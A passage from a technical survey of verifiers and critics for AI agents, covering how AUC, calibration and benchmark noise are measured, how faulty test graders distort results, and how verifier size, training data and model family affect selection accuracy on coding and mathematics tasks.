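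In that example w is 18%. With ten attempts at each of 500 tasks it is about 0.07%, so the pooled AUC barely reflects choices within a task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested predictors on 80,036 coding trajectories. One based only on how often the same model failed the same task had a pooled AUC of 0.945 and a within-task AUC of 0.500. Predictors based on the first five turns of an attempt scored 0.686 pooled and 0.543 within tasks. The study was about stopping failing agents early, which is harder than judging a finished attempt.

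Pooling can inflate a verifier's AUC much less when the attempts are finished. Iyengar measured a pooled AUC of 0.79 and a within-task AUC of 0.75 for the patch judge on SWE-bench Verified. The judge gave higher scores on easier tasks (a task's average score had a correlation of 0.59 with its solve rate), but it could also tell good patches from bad ones within a task. By the formula for two attempts, the pooled AUC implies a recovered share of 58%, and the within-task AUC implies 50%.

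### Calibration

A verifier is well calibrated if about 70% of the attempts it scores at 0.7 are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort attempts into bins by score, take the gap between the average score and the share of correct attempts in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of attempts.

A low ECE doesn't make a verifier useful for selection. If an agent solves 30% of tasks and the verifier scores every attempt at 0.3, the calibration error is zero, but the scores can't be used to choose between attempts. Conversely, squeezing all the scores towards the middle worsens calibration but doesn't change their order, so the same attempts are picked. Landesberg recalibrated the five judges without changing the order of their scores. The overall correlation improved by about 23% on average, while the recovered share fell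 by about 0.3 points.

Calibration matters when the system decides whether to submit anything or whether to make another attempt. Those decisions depend on the scores of the attempts it would submit, so *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) reports a "best-of-N ECE", computed only on the chosen answers.

### How many tasks are enough?

Agent benchmarks are small, so chance can produce differences of several points. If an agent solves a share p of n independent tasks, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). This is about 1.9 points for a score of 75% on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and about 3.8 points for a score of 85% on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction. The uncertainty may be larger, because an agent tends to solve or fail tasks from the same software project together. *Adding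 Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for clustered standard errors, which account for this.

Two verifiers can be compared much more precisely when they choose from the same attempts, because most of the chance variation from the selection of benchmark tasks affects both equally. The difference in their accuracy comes only from tasks where one picks a correct attempt and the other doesn't. If, out of 500 tasks, verifier A alone is right on 25 and verifier B alone on 10, A leads by 3 points, with a standard error of about √35/500, or 1.2 points. Treating the two results as separate experiments would give a standard error of about 2.7 points, too large to distinguish the lead from noise. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), pairing results by task can make it possible to detect differences several times smaller.

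*SkillTV-Bench* (2026) used a paired design of this kind for agents. Every judging method chose from the same randomly drawn batches of stored trajectories, with eight draws for each task and batch size. Repeating the draws reduces the effect of chance in which attempts end up in a batch. *Blind Spots* (2026) removed that source of noise by averaging over every possible batch from 32 stored attempts at each task. Neither approach makes up for having few tasks, and the SkillTV-Bench experiment had only 14.

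Tasks on which every attempt passes or every attempt fails provide no information about the verifier. They add nothing to the opportunity and always cancel in a paired comparison. Only 36 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks that Sun and colleagues used had mixed results. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found similar shares in ten attempts at each of 500 SWE-bench tasks, with mixed results on 203 tasks for one open model and 174 for another. More attempts per task make mixed results more likely. A task that an agent solves 90% of the time produces mixed results in 34% of batches of four attempts and 81% of batches of 16.

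A team that plots accuracy against the number of attempts and reports the highest point will tend to overstate the gain, because that point is partly lucky. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026) argue in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* that a team choosing a point this way needs a confidence band that covers the whole curve. On 100 multiple-choice questions, 6,400 answers were enough to draw a curve for up to 64 attempts. Estimating the whole curve to within about 3 points took 192,000 answers with a standard method and 79,133 with theirs. Comparing many verifiers at once can also overstate the gain, because one of them may lead by luck. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, recommends combining pairing with a correction for the number of comparisons.

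### When the benchmark's grader is wrong

All of these measures assume that the benchmark grades each attempt correctly. Coding agents are graded by tests, which are sometimes wrong too. *UTBoost* (2025) traced 79 wrongly passed patches on SWE-bench Verified to a faulty parser, the program that reads the test results. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that weak tests overstate agents' performance by 2.3%. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), an adversarial auditor rejected 26.8% of the patches that had passed every test, by writing new tests that the developers' own fix passed and the agent's patch failed. Some of the rejected patches may be reasonable fixes that merely differ from the official one.

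The benchmark counts it as an error when a verifier correctly rejects a bad patch that passes the tests. More attempts make this problem worse. Suppose an agent can't solve a task, but 2% of its wrong patches pass the tests. With 16 attempts, there is a 28% chance that at least one passes, and the task then counts towards coverage. Even a perfect verifier would have a recovered share below 100%, because it would reject these patches.

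Tests can also reject correct patches. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), researchers relaxed SWE-bench Verified tests that seemed to demand more than the issue asked for. More than 60% of the failing patches they regraded then passed, compared with about a third on tasks whose tests had not seemed too demanding.

Stricter tests fix some labelling errors and introduce others. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified, then found by manual review that 53 of the 500 tasks now had tests tied to details of the official fix. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) rechecked 90 patches that had already been run through both the original and the strengthened tests. Eight patches labelled wrong were correct, and three labelled correct were wrong. Such errors affect both verifiers in a comparison, but they don't cancel if one verifier was trained on labels from the same tests,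 because it may have learned to repeat the tests' mistakes.

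## Does a larger verifier make the agent more accurate?

Larger verifiers usually pick better attempts, but the gain ranges from almost nothing to 17 percentage points. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, coding problems and questions about documents. Measuring the effect of size alone requires keeping the agent model fixed and changing only the verifier's number of parameters, which is hard because larger models often also differ in design or training.

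### School mathematics

Cobbe and colleagues varied the sizes of the agent model and the verifier separately on GSM8K, their set of school mathematics problems, using mainly GPT-3 models with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. A large agent model with a small verifier did much better than a small agent model with a large verifier. Even a verifier much smaller than the agent model helped a lot, so the researchers suspected that verifiers often rely on coarse cues instead of checking the reasoning thoroughly.

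Liu, Bubeck and colleagues seemed to find the opposite in *TinyGSM* (2023). They trained agent models and verifiers of 125 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters and tested every pairing on GSM8K. For each problem, the agent model wrote 48 short Python programs and the verifier picked one.

| | 125M agent model | 350M agent model | 1.3B agent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt, no verifier | 63.1% | 65.9% | 68.2% |
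| 125M verifier | 68.9% | 68.8% | 71.7% |
| 350M verifier | 67.3% | 71.3% | 78.3% |
| 1.3B verifier | 76.1% | 79.2% | 81.5% |

Averaged over the grid, increasing the verifier from 125M to 1.3B parameters added 9.1 points of accuracy, while the same increase in the agent model added 6.4. The smallest agent model with the largest verifier reached 76.1%, compared with 71.7% for the largest agent model with the smallest verifier. An earlier version of the largest agent model had a coverage of 94% with 32 attempts. If coverage was roughly similar for this version, the smallest verifier recovered about 14% of the possible gain for that model, and the largest verifier recovered about half.

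The two results probably don't conflict, because the agent models were so different. Liu and colleagues trained theirs on 12.3 million synthetic problems with solutions by GPT-3.5. After this training, even the 125M model reached 63.1%, and a model ten times larger scored only 5.1 points higher. Cobbe and colleagues trained theirs on about 7,500 problems. Their 6B model solved only about a fifth of the test problems in one attempt, and the 175B model did far better. The agent model's size will matter more than the verifier's if larger agent models are much more accurate to begin with, but the verifier's size can matter more if good training data has already closed most of that gap. This explanation fits both results, but neither experiment tested it, and the experiments also differed in the range of sizes and in whether solutions were in English or Python.

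The *TinyGSM* results are also uneven. The 125M agent model did worse with the 350M verifier than with the 125M one. That could be chance, since each score has a standard error of a little over 1 point. It could also be because each verifier started as a copy of a trained agent model, and only a verifier of the same size could start as a copy of the model it checks. Cobbe and colleagues found that starting from the agent model worked slightly better than starting from the original pretrained model. But this difference in starting point can't explain every dip. On SVAMP, a set of 1,000 reworded arithmetic problems, the 350M agent model scored lowest with the verifier of its own size (68.7%, compared with 70.0% with the 125M verifier and 79.0% with the 1.3B verifier).

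Changing the verifier's training data improved accuracy almost as much as moving up one verifier size. When Liu and colleagues trained the 1.3B verifier on attempts from several stages of the agent model's training instead of one, accuracy rose 2.6 points, from 78.9% to 81.5%. Going from the 350M to the 1.3B verifier added 3.2 points for the same agent model.

### Verifiers that reason before scoring

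The verifiers in both of those experiments gave a score without writing out any reasoning. *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu et al., 2026) introduces a verifier that works through a solution in two directions. A forward agent starts from the problem and checks whether each step follows from the one before. A backward agent starts from the final answer and works out what must be true for that answer to be correct, which can expose a solution that is consistent but ignores one of the problem's conditions.

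Each agent first plans its checks, then does them one at a time, running Python up to three times. It then reviews the results and answers true or false. The score is the probability the model gives to "true", averaged over the two directions. In one example, a solution gave the number of ways to choose 3 things from 34 as 5,884. A verifier that only wrote out its reasoning repeated the error and accepted the solution, while the new one ran the calculation, got 5,984 and rejected it.

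Zhang and colleagues trained a single model, Qwen3-4B, for both roles. They sampled eight solutions to each training problem and dropped problems where all eight were right or all were wrong. A language model then checked the remaining solutions in one direction or the other, and they kept the checks that reached the correct verdict. They trained Qwen3-4B to imitate 15,000 of these, then used reinforcement learning on another 50,000 samples, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Both stages depended only on whether the verdict was correct, so they could also reinforce poor checking that happened to reach the right verdict.

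Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 128 solutions to each problem, and every verifier chose from the same pool. On MATH-500, the trained verifier's picks were right 79.0% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the original Qwen3-4B prompted as an ordinary judge. The trained verifier still reached 77.4% without Python, so most of the improvement came from the training and the planned checks. On Gaokao2023, a set of Chinese exam problems, the trained verifier scored 57.4% with Python and 55.1% without it, while the ordinary judge scored 51.9%.

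In the same test, parameter count was a poor guide to accuracy across different kinds of verifier. A 70B outcome reward model reached 55.4% on MATH-500, while a 7B process reward model reached 70.2%. The 7B model also beat the new verifier on GSM8K, by 95.4% to 93.3%. When the verifiers wrote feedback that the agent model used to revise its answer, one round with the trained 4B verifier brought MATH-500 accuracy to 84.2%, versus 83.0% with a 14B reasoning model.

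Zhang and colleagues then compared three sizes of Qwen3 as verifiers in their framework. On MATH-500, accuracy rose from 62.2% with the 0.6B verifier to 68.0% with the 1.7B and 79.0% with the 4B. On Gaokao2023, it rose from 43.1% to 48.3% and 57.4%. The gap between the smallest and largest verifier on Gaokao2023 grew from 10.6 points with 32 attempts to 14.3 with 128, because the extra attempts raised accuracy with the 4B verifier but not with the 0.6B one. Dorner and colleagues had found a similar pattern when they compared a 4B and a 32B verifier on GSM8K.

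However, the 4B verifier's score of 57.4% seems to include the effect of training. The paper describes all three verifiers as untrained, but the scores for the 4B one are identical to those of the trained verifier. It also reports that the untrained version beat the ordinary judge by at most 2.6 points on Gaokao2023, which would put it at no more than about 54.5% with 128 attempts. If the two smaller verifiers really were untrained, training accounts for at least about 3 of the 9.1 points gained by moving to the 4B verifier.

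The comparison between verifier sizes also doesn't hold computation constant. The 4B model uses almost seven times as much computation per token as the 0.6B model. Zhang and colleagues found that checking each solution several times and averaging the scores improved selection, so a small verifier given the same computation as a larger one might close part of the gap between them.

### Verifiers that supply a training reward

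Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LongR*, found a much smaller effect of size when they used the verifier to train a model that answers questions about long documents. The model quotes passages from the document as it reasons, and the verifier rewards quotations that the document makes easier to predict:

reward = 1 − L(quotation, given question and document) / L(quotation alone),

where L is the average negative log-probability per token, a measure of how surprising the text is. A random ID code is almost impossible to guess without the document and easy to predict with it, so quoting one earned 0.91 in their example. A common-sense sentence is fairly predictable anyway and earned 0.38. The model also receives fixed rewards for a correct answer and for the right format.

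They trained an 8B model this way with different verifiers and tested it on LongBench v2, which has 503 multiple-choice questions. The model scored 34.59% with a 1.7B verifier, 36.23% with a 4B verifier and 36.83% with a 32B verifier. The same model trained with the same instructions about quoting, but without the verifier's reward, scored 31.81%. The 1.7B verifier thus produced more than half of the gain achieved with the 32B verifier, and going from 4B to 32B added only 0.6 points. A 4B model trained with the same three verifiers scored 35.09%, 35.44% and 36.08%, respectively.

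Differences this small are hard to tell from noise. Yu and colleagues tested one trained model, the 8B model with the 4B verifier, using three random seeds. It scored 36.23%, 37.77% and 35.79%, a standard deviation of 1.04 points. Repeating the training would presumably add more variation. A small change to the reward, preventing it from falling below −1, raised the score with the 4B verifier to 36.98%, slightly above the earlier score with the 32B verifier.

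Even if the gain levels off, that may not apply to verifiers that judge correctness. In *LongR*, a fixed rule checks the answer, and the verifier only measures how predictable a quotation is. A small model can probably do that nearly as well as a large one.

*CodeScaler* (2026) used reward models of 1.7B, 4B and 8B for both training and selection, on coding problems that don't involve an agent. Accuracy after training against them was 35.40%, 37.20% and 38.56%. When the reward models picked one of eight attempts, it was 38.16%, 39.82% and 44.15%. The last step in size was therefore worth 1.4 points in training and 4.3 in selection. An existing 8B reward model, SkyworkRM, selected better than the 4B *CodeScaler* model (41.17%) but produced a much weaker model when used for training (29.33%), so size and selection accuracy are both poor guides to how well a verifier will work as a reward. (Size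 may also affect how hard an agent can be optimised against a verifier before its true performance drops.)

### Can three sizes support a scaling law?

A scaling law is a formula that predicts performance from size. One common form, for a verifier with S parameters, is

accuracy = C − A × S^(−α),

where C is the level that accuracy approaches, A sets how far below it a small verifier falls, and α sets how quickly the gap closes. The formula has three unknown constants, so if three scores rise and gradually level off, it can fit them exactly. A perfect fit is then no evidence that the formula is right.

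The *LongR* scores show how unstable such a fit can be. For the 8B model, fitting them gives α ≈ 1.5 and a limit of 36.9%. Using the 4B verifier's score from the third seed halves α to about 0.76. With its score from the second seed, the 4B verifier beats the 32B one, so no rising curve fits. The middle point comes from the same trained model in all three cases.

Ladders with different spacing are easier to compare by the points gained each time the verifier doubles in size:

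| Task and use of the verifier | Sizes | Points per doubling, first step | Points per doubling, second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (Gaokao2023), selection | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| Document questions, training an 8B model | 1.7B, 4B, 32B | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Document questions, training a 4B model | 1.7B, 4B, 32B | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Coding problems, selection | 1.7B, 4B, 8B | 1.3 | 4.3 |
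| Coding problems, training | 1.7B, 4B, 8B | 1.5 | 1.4 |

In both selection experiments, the gain per doubling grows with verifier size, which the formula above doesn't allow. In training, it stays about level or shrinks. The mathematics gains may include an effect of training the verifier, and the coding result rests on a single step up in size, so these experiments don't establish that size matters more for selection than for training. The pattern can also depend on the test. On RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, the same three *CodeScaler* models gained 3.3 points per doubling in the first step and 1.2 in the second, the reverse of their pattern in selection.

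Extrapolating increases the uncertainty. If each further doubling in verifier size raised accuracy on Gaokao2023 at the first step's rate, accuracy with a 32B verifier would reach about 68%. At the second step's rate it would reach 80%, and if the gains levelled off as in *LongR*, only about 58%. With a fourth size, researchers could fit the curve to three points and test its prediction for the fourth, but they would also need repeated runs to know how large an error to expect from chance.

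### Robots and software agents

Only two of the experiments that varied verifier size used agents that act in an environment, and one of those agents was a robot. *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (Kwok, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a verifier called CoVer to score how well a robot arm's planned movements match an instruction and a camera image. The paper compared versions with 250 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 recorded situations, the verifier had to pick the robot's actual movement from 64 candidates, and it succeeded more often with each increase in size.

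The verifiers differed in more than size. Between the two smaller versions, the text-processing part grew from 40 million to 280 million parameters and came from a newer family of models, while the image-processing part stayed at 90 million. Kwok, Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement between these versions mainly to better handling of language. The comparison also measures only how often the verifier finds the recorded movement, although another movement might have completed the task just as well.

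They measured task success only with the largest version, using three copies together. In simulation, this raised a robot's average success rate from 41.5% to 57.0% on familiar tasks and from 29.7% to 61.0% in scenes with unfamiliar objects. RoboMonkey, an older verifier with 7 billion parameters, lowered the rates to 7.5% and 24.7%. Their explanation is that RoboMonkey had learned from a different robot model's movements, and that it judges single steps while this robot plans several at once. Such a mismatch can apparently lower success rates by far more than extra parameters raise them.

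For software agents, *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) compares a trained 4B verifier, Scout, with two of Google's general-purpose models. All three chose from the same trajectories.

| Verifier | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Scout (4B) | 90.2% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 80.9% | 77.4% |

Google doesn't publish the sizes of its Gemini models, but the two compared here are almost certainly far larger than Scout. Scout beat the next best verifier by about five tasks on Terminal-Bench and three on SWE-bench Verified, and the smaller lead could easily be due to chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the more capable of the two Gemini models, was the better verifier on one benchmark and the worse on the other. Scout was trained specifically as a verifier, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of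 size, but it does show that a small specialised verifier can do at least as well as much larger general models.

*SWE-Lego* (2026) comes closest to testing a range of verifier sizes for software agents, although it compares only two, 8B and 30B. Each verifier picked from attempts by an 8B agent and a 32B agent to fix software issues. The verifier's size made almost no difference for the 8B agent, but the larger verifier picked better attempts by the 32B agent, especially when there were many to choose from. One possible explanation in the paper is that the stronger agent makes subtler mistakes, which a small verifier is more likely to miss.

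The larger verifier is built on Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, a model specialised for programming, while the smaller one is built on the general-purpose Qwen3-8B. The larger model activates only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, so it uses less computation per token than the smaller one. Its advantage with the stronger agent could come from its total size, its knowledge of code, or both.

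## Does the gain depend on which agent is being checked?

In the *SWE-Lego* experiment, a larger verifier helped a 32B agent but made almost no difference to an 8B one. A verifier's error rates depend on the attempts it judges, and therefore on the agent that made them. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models this by giving each wrong attempt its own probability of being accepted, so a verifier's false-accept rate is an average over the errors a particular agent makes. A verifier could catch nearly all errors planted at random and still miss most of the ones its agent tends to make, so the paper recommends measuring it only on that agent's own errors.

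### How the agent changes a verifier's error rates

*Variation in Verification* has the broadest measurements. It tested GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered questions and judged the answers of all 15 models, including its own. The 12 benchmarks contained 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 verbal reasoning problems, so none of the tasks involved an agent. Each model answered every problem 64 times, and the paper measured a problem's difficulty by the average share of correct answers across models. A judge saw the problem and one answer, wrote out its reasoning, and ended with "correct" or "incorrect".

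Judges accepted more of the correct answers on easier problems (a higher true-accept rate), but the share of wrong answers they caught had no consistent relationship with difficulty. This is probably because a judge often solves the problem itself and compares the results, so it rejects a correct answer when its own solution is wrong. On hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's wrongful rejections contained a mistake in its own solution.

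The strength of the model that wrote the answers mainly affected the judge's false-accept rate. On problems that every model got wrong at least once, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong mathematics answers by the weaker Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. If both models were right half the time and the judge accepted all their correct answers, its precision would reach its ceiling, which is 76% for Llama-3.1-8B and 55% for Qwen3-32B.

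Weaker models make errors that are easier to see, such as contradicting themselves, making arithmetic mistakes, or never giving a final answer. When a language model searched 98,782 wrong answers for such errors, it found fewer in the stronger models' answers. A strong model is more likely to overlook a case early and then reason consistently from that mistake.

### Subtler errors or a badly placed threshold?

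Test suites show the same pattern, as in the HumanEval comparison of Vicuna-7B with GPT-4o. Iyengar found a rank correlation of 0.97 between a model's single-attempt accuracy and the tests' false-accept rate across all 17 models in that comparison, and 0.95 across 10 models on MBPP.

Verifiers that give a score may accept a larger model's wrong answers more often simply because they score all its answers higher. Iyengar compared 19 reward models on wrong answers to MATH-500 from Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. With one fixed acceptance threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted the 70B model's wrong answers more often. When Iyengar set a separate threshold for each Llama model, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did, which is about what chance would produce. This suggests that the reward models were not much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from the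 larger model.

If that is right, a threshold tuned on an old agent will be too lenient for a stronger one, and resetting it will fix the problem. A system that submits the highest-scoring attempt by a single agent needs no correction, because the shift affects all of that agent's attempts. Tests have no threshold to reset, because a program only passes or fails them.

Part of the rise from 32% to 83% in *Variation in Verification* could also come from judges being more lenient in general, since they accepted more of the stronger models' correct answers too. The judges gave only a verdict, so there was no score to check this against. Iyengar's own result comes from one pair of related models on one mathematics benchmark, and it doesn't rule out that strong models' errors are also harder to detect.

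### Where a stronger verifier stops paying

*Variation in Verification* measured a judge's strength by how many of the problems it could solve itself. Stronger judges were more accurate overall, with accuracy here meaning the average of the true-accept rate and the share of wrong answers caught. But the relationship depended on difficulty:

| Share of answers that were correct | Effect of a stronger judge |
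|---|---|
| 10–30% (hard) | In mathematics, accuracy levels off at about 65%; in the other subjects it hardly changes |
| 40–50% (medium) | Accuracy rises steadily (correlation above 0.9) |
| 80–90% (easy) | Accuracy rises faster once the judge can solve about 90% of the problems itself |

The paper then compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as judges that filter another model's answers. GPT-4o's advantage was smallest on the easiest and hardest problems, and when a strong model had written the answers. In those cases the small judge was a good substitute for GPT-4o only because neither judge helped much. When a strong model wrote the answers, filtering raised the share of correct answers by at most 10 percentage points.

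A good judge can close much of the accuracy gap between a weak model and a stronger one. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B trailed Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points before GPT-4o filtered their answers and by 2.5 points afterwards. Across all the problems in a subject, filtering typically closed a smaller share of the gap, 30–50%.

These results seem to conflict with *SWE-Lego*, where the larger verifier helped more with the stronger agent. Both could be true if a stronger verifier helps most when the agent's errors are too subtle for a weak verifier to catch but not for a strong one. The strongest models in *Variation in Verification* were probably better at mathematics than either judge, so many of their errors may have been too subtle for either judge to catch. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

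### Checking its own work, a relative's or a stranger's

Verifiers may also miss errors because they would make the same ones. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 models on nine benchmarks of mathematics, logic puzzles, science and general knowledge, again without agents. They measured a verifier's usefulness by its verifier gain:

verifier gain = precision − accuracy.

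The gain is precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) minus accuracy (the share of all answers that are correct). If a model is right 60% of the time and 75% of the answers the verifier accepts are right, the gain is 15 points. This estimates how much accuracy would rise if the model kept answering until the verifier accepted an answer. The gain is more informative than the verifier's own accuracy, because a verifier that accepts every answer from a model that is right 90% of the time is itself 90% accurate but has a gain of zero.

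Lu and colleagues checked the measure on 144 pairings of 12 models, with up to ten attempts per problem. Pairings with a higher verifier gain improved more, and the gain matched the improvement more closely with ten attempts than with three. Because the measure is a ceiling calculated from average rates, it can overstate the improvement when problems differ in difficulty.

They then compared models checking their own answers, answers by other models in the same family (such as two sizes of Llama 3), and answers by models from other families. Gains were lowest for a model's own answers, slightly higher within the family and highest across families. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and others in their family, but slightly fewer from other families. Training Qwen models to reason made them better at the tasks and at checking other families,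 but worse at checking their own answers.

One explanation is that a model that misreads a problem while solving it will often misread it again while checking. Lu and colleagues found support for this. The more similar the text of two models' solutions was, the more of each other's wrong answers the models accepted.

Stronger models may also have already caught their easier mistakes while answering. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. These phrases show that a model habitually checks its work, but they don't measure how often it finds errors. If it does catch the easier ones, a second check by the same model can find mostly errors that the first check missed. Another family's answers still contain errors that a strong model can recognise.

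The averages also don't separate the effect of family from the effect of model strength. When one of the strongest models checks its own answers, it has to find a strong model's errors. When it checks other families, many of the answers come from weaker models, which make more obvious errors and have more room to improve. This difference could explain some of the apparent benefit of using a verifier from another family. A cleaner test would give the same answers to two equally capable verifiers, only one of which is from the same family as the model that wrote them.

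Different models can also miss the same errors. Of 11,015 wrong answers that Llama-3.1-70B gave to MATH-500 problems, a third were marked correct by at least six of the eight LLM judges whose verdicts Iyengar analyzed.

A related problem is self-preference, a judge's tendency to give higher scores to its own family's output. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), four judges scored customer-service agents, and each favored its own family most, though GPT-5 did so by the smallest margin. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong pattern of self-preference. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points out that a simple difference in scores can mix bias with real differences in quality, which makes such scores hard to interpret. The false-accept rates that Lu and colleagues measured don't have this problem because they count only answers known to be wrong.

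### Agents that check their own work

Stronger agents also seem to miss more of their own errors. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared the results of ten agents' own checks with those of the official tests on Terminal-Bench 2.1. They located the point in each trajectory where the agent first had a complete solution, recreated that state in a fresh environment and ran the official tests on it.

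On average, the agents caught 61% of their wrong first solutions. The four strongest (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.2) caught 49–58%, while six weaker Qwen agents caught 63–72%. The strong agents' failures probably came from harder tasks, which could explain some of the difference.

But the strong agents' accuracy still rose more between the first solution and the last, by 28–37 points compared with 15–25 for the Qwen agents. The strong agents repaired 68–76% of the errors they caught, compared with 24–55% for the Qwen agents. The models that Lu and colleagues studied could only accept or reject a finished answer. An agent can run its program, read the error message and fix the fault, so its gain depends on how well it repairs errors as well as how many it notices.

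### Can a small critic help a larger agent?

If noticing a mistake takes less skill than fixing it, a small model might be able to guide a larger one. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained critics with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters to advise six larger coding agents. These critics comment while an agent is still working, instead of choosing among finished attempts.

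Every five or ten steps, the critic reads the task, the trajectory so far and its own earlier comments. It looks for 12 kinds of error, such as repeating a step, misunderstanding the problem or failing to check the work. For each error it finds, it cites evidence and suggests how to recover. It then judges whether the agent is on track and adds a sentence or two of guidance. Its instructions forbid it to write code or commands. Once the agent has used 100 of its 150 steps, the critic also gets a reminder to put submission first.

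In one run on Django, a web framework, the agent kept using an editing command that inserted another copy of the same method. The critic pointed out the repetition and told it to edit the file differently. The agent submitted a correct patch ten steps later.

Both critics learned by imitating comments that Claude Opus 4.6 had written on attempts at 500 other tasks. The 4B critic also had a second stage of training, in which it wrote ten comments at a time, Opus picked the best and the worst, and training made comments like the best more likely. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that each agent solved.

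| Agent | No critic | Untrained 4B critic | Trained 4B critic | Trained 8B critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8% | 10.2% | 14.4% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0% | 20.2% | 26.2% | 25.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0% | 6.8% | 14.8% | 13.0% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash (30B) | 21.6% | 29.8% | 35.8% | 37.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4% | 16.8% | 34.8% | 31.4% |
| o3-mini | 19.0% | 20.4% | 28.2% | 29.4% |

The agents gained between 5.6 and 16.0 points with the better of the two trained critics. The smallest gain has a 95% confidence interval of 2.8 to 8.4 points. Each critic's score is the better of two results, one with comments every five steps and the other every ten, which slightly inflates the scores. Each run with a critic shared its opening steps with the run without one, so chance differences early on would not affect the comparison.

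Adding a second model as an untrained critic gave GLM-4.7-Flash more than half of the gain it got from the trained 4B critic, but made GPT-OSS-120B worse. Training mattered slightly more than size. After the first stage of training, the 8B critic beat the 4B one by an average of 1.8 points, while the second stage added 2.5 points to the 4B critic.

Some of the benefit came from getting agents to finish. GLM-4.7-Flash submitted a patch in 36% of runs without a critic and 83% with the 8B critic, but the share of its submitted patches that were correct fell from 60% to 45%. GPT-OSS-120B submitted a patch in 95% of runs even without a critic. Adding the 4B critic raised the share of tasks in which it edited at least one of the right files from 57% to 76%, which suggests that the critic's guidance helped it find the bug.

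Small critics still help much less than a strong one. Under the same ban on code and commands, Opus raised the two Qwen agents by about 18 points each, roughly three times as much as the small critics did. Without the ban, it raised Qwen3-32B from 8.8% to 40.6%. But in 23 of the 50 tasks that Gandhi and colleagues examined, the agent had copied more than 30% of its patch directly from Opus, so the critic was doing much of the agent's work in those tasks.

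The six agents were larger than their critics but not strong by current standards. None solved more than 22% of the tasks without a critic. Luo and colleagues report 62% on the same benchmark for Qwen3.5-9B, though with different software around the model. A stronger agent makes fewer of the obvious mistakes that a small critic can spot, such as getting stuck in loops.

*Opera* (Mei, Hu et al., 2026) tested a much stronger critic, GPT-5.6 Sol, with four coding agents on three benchmarks. The critic generally helped less when the agent's own success rate was higher. When it intervened, stronger agents were more likely than weaker ones to solve tasks they had never solved alone, but also more likely to fail tasks they had always solved alone. Mei and colleagues suggest that stronger agents act more readily on advice, good or bad. A small critic's misjudgments could therefore hurt a strong agent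 more than a weak one.

Mei and colleagues also let each agent act as its own critic. On the two benchmarks where it could solve any tasks, Qwen3.5-9B, the weakest agent, gained at most 2.7 points from critiquing itself, but at least 12.4 with GPT-5.6 Sol as its critic. They think Qwen3.5-9B had the same blind spots as a critic that it had as an agent. Two stronger agents, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, each gained 6.2 points on the hardest benchmark from critiquing themselves. Those gains may come partly from the extra computation, which the comparison didn't control for.

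## How do verifiers for coding agents improve with training data and context?

Every training example for a coding-agent verifier needs a full agent run, called a trajectory, and a working copy of a software project, so training sets were small at first. Pan and colleagues used 2,636 trajectories in December 2024. A year later, *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) used about 100,000. Trajectories also grew longer, which made a verifier's context length (the amount of text it can take in at once) another limit.

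### A straight line on a log scale

Pan and colleagues trained their verifier on equal numbers of successful and failed attempts, drawn from the same sources. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 443 of the successful attempts, and the agent that the verifier would later judge produced the other 875.

On SWE-bench Verified, accuracy rose from 20.6% with one attempt to 29.8% with eight and 32.0% with 16. The increase was roughly linear in the logarithm of the number of attempts, as the first three doublings added about 3 points each and the fourth added 2.2. The verifier recovered about half of the possible gain with both eight and 16 attempts.

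The source of the training examples mattered a lot. With eight attempts per task, a verifier trained on attempts by the agent, GPT-4o and Claude reached about 27%, while one trained only on GPT-4o's and Claude's attempts levelled off at around 22%. Training only on the agent's own attempts gave a moderate improvement. Training these verifiers updated all of the model's weights. Using LoRA, which updates only a small set of added weights, raised the result from 27.2% to the 29.8% above, perhaps because it makes a small training set harder to memorise.

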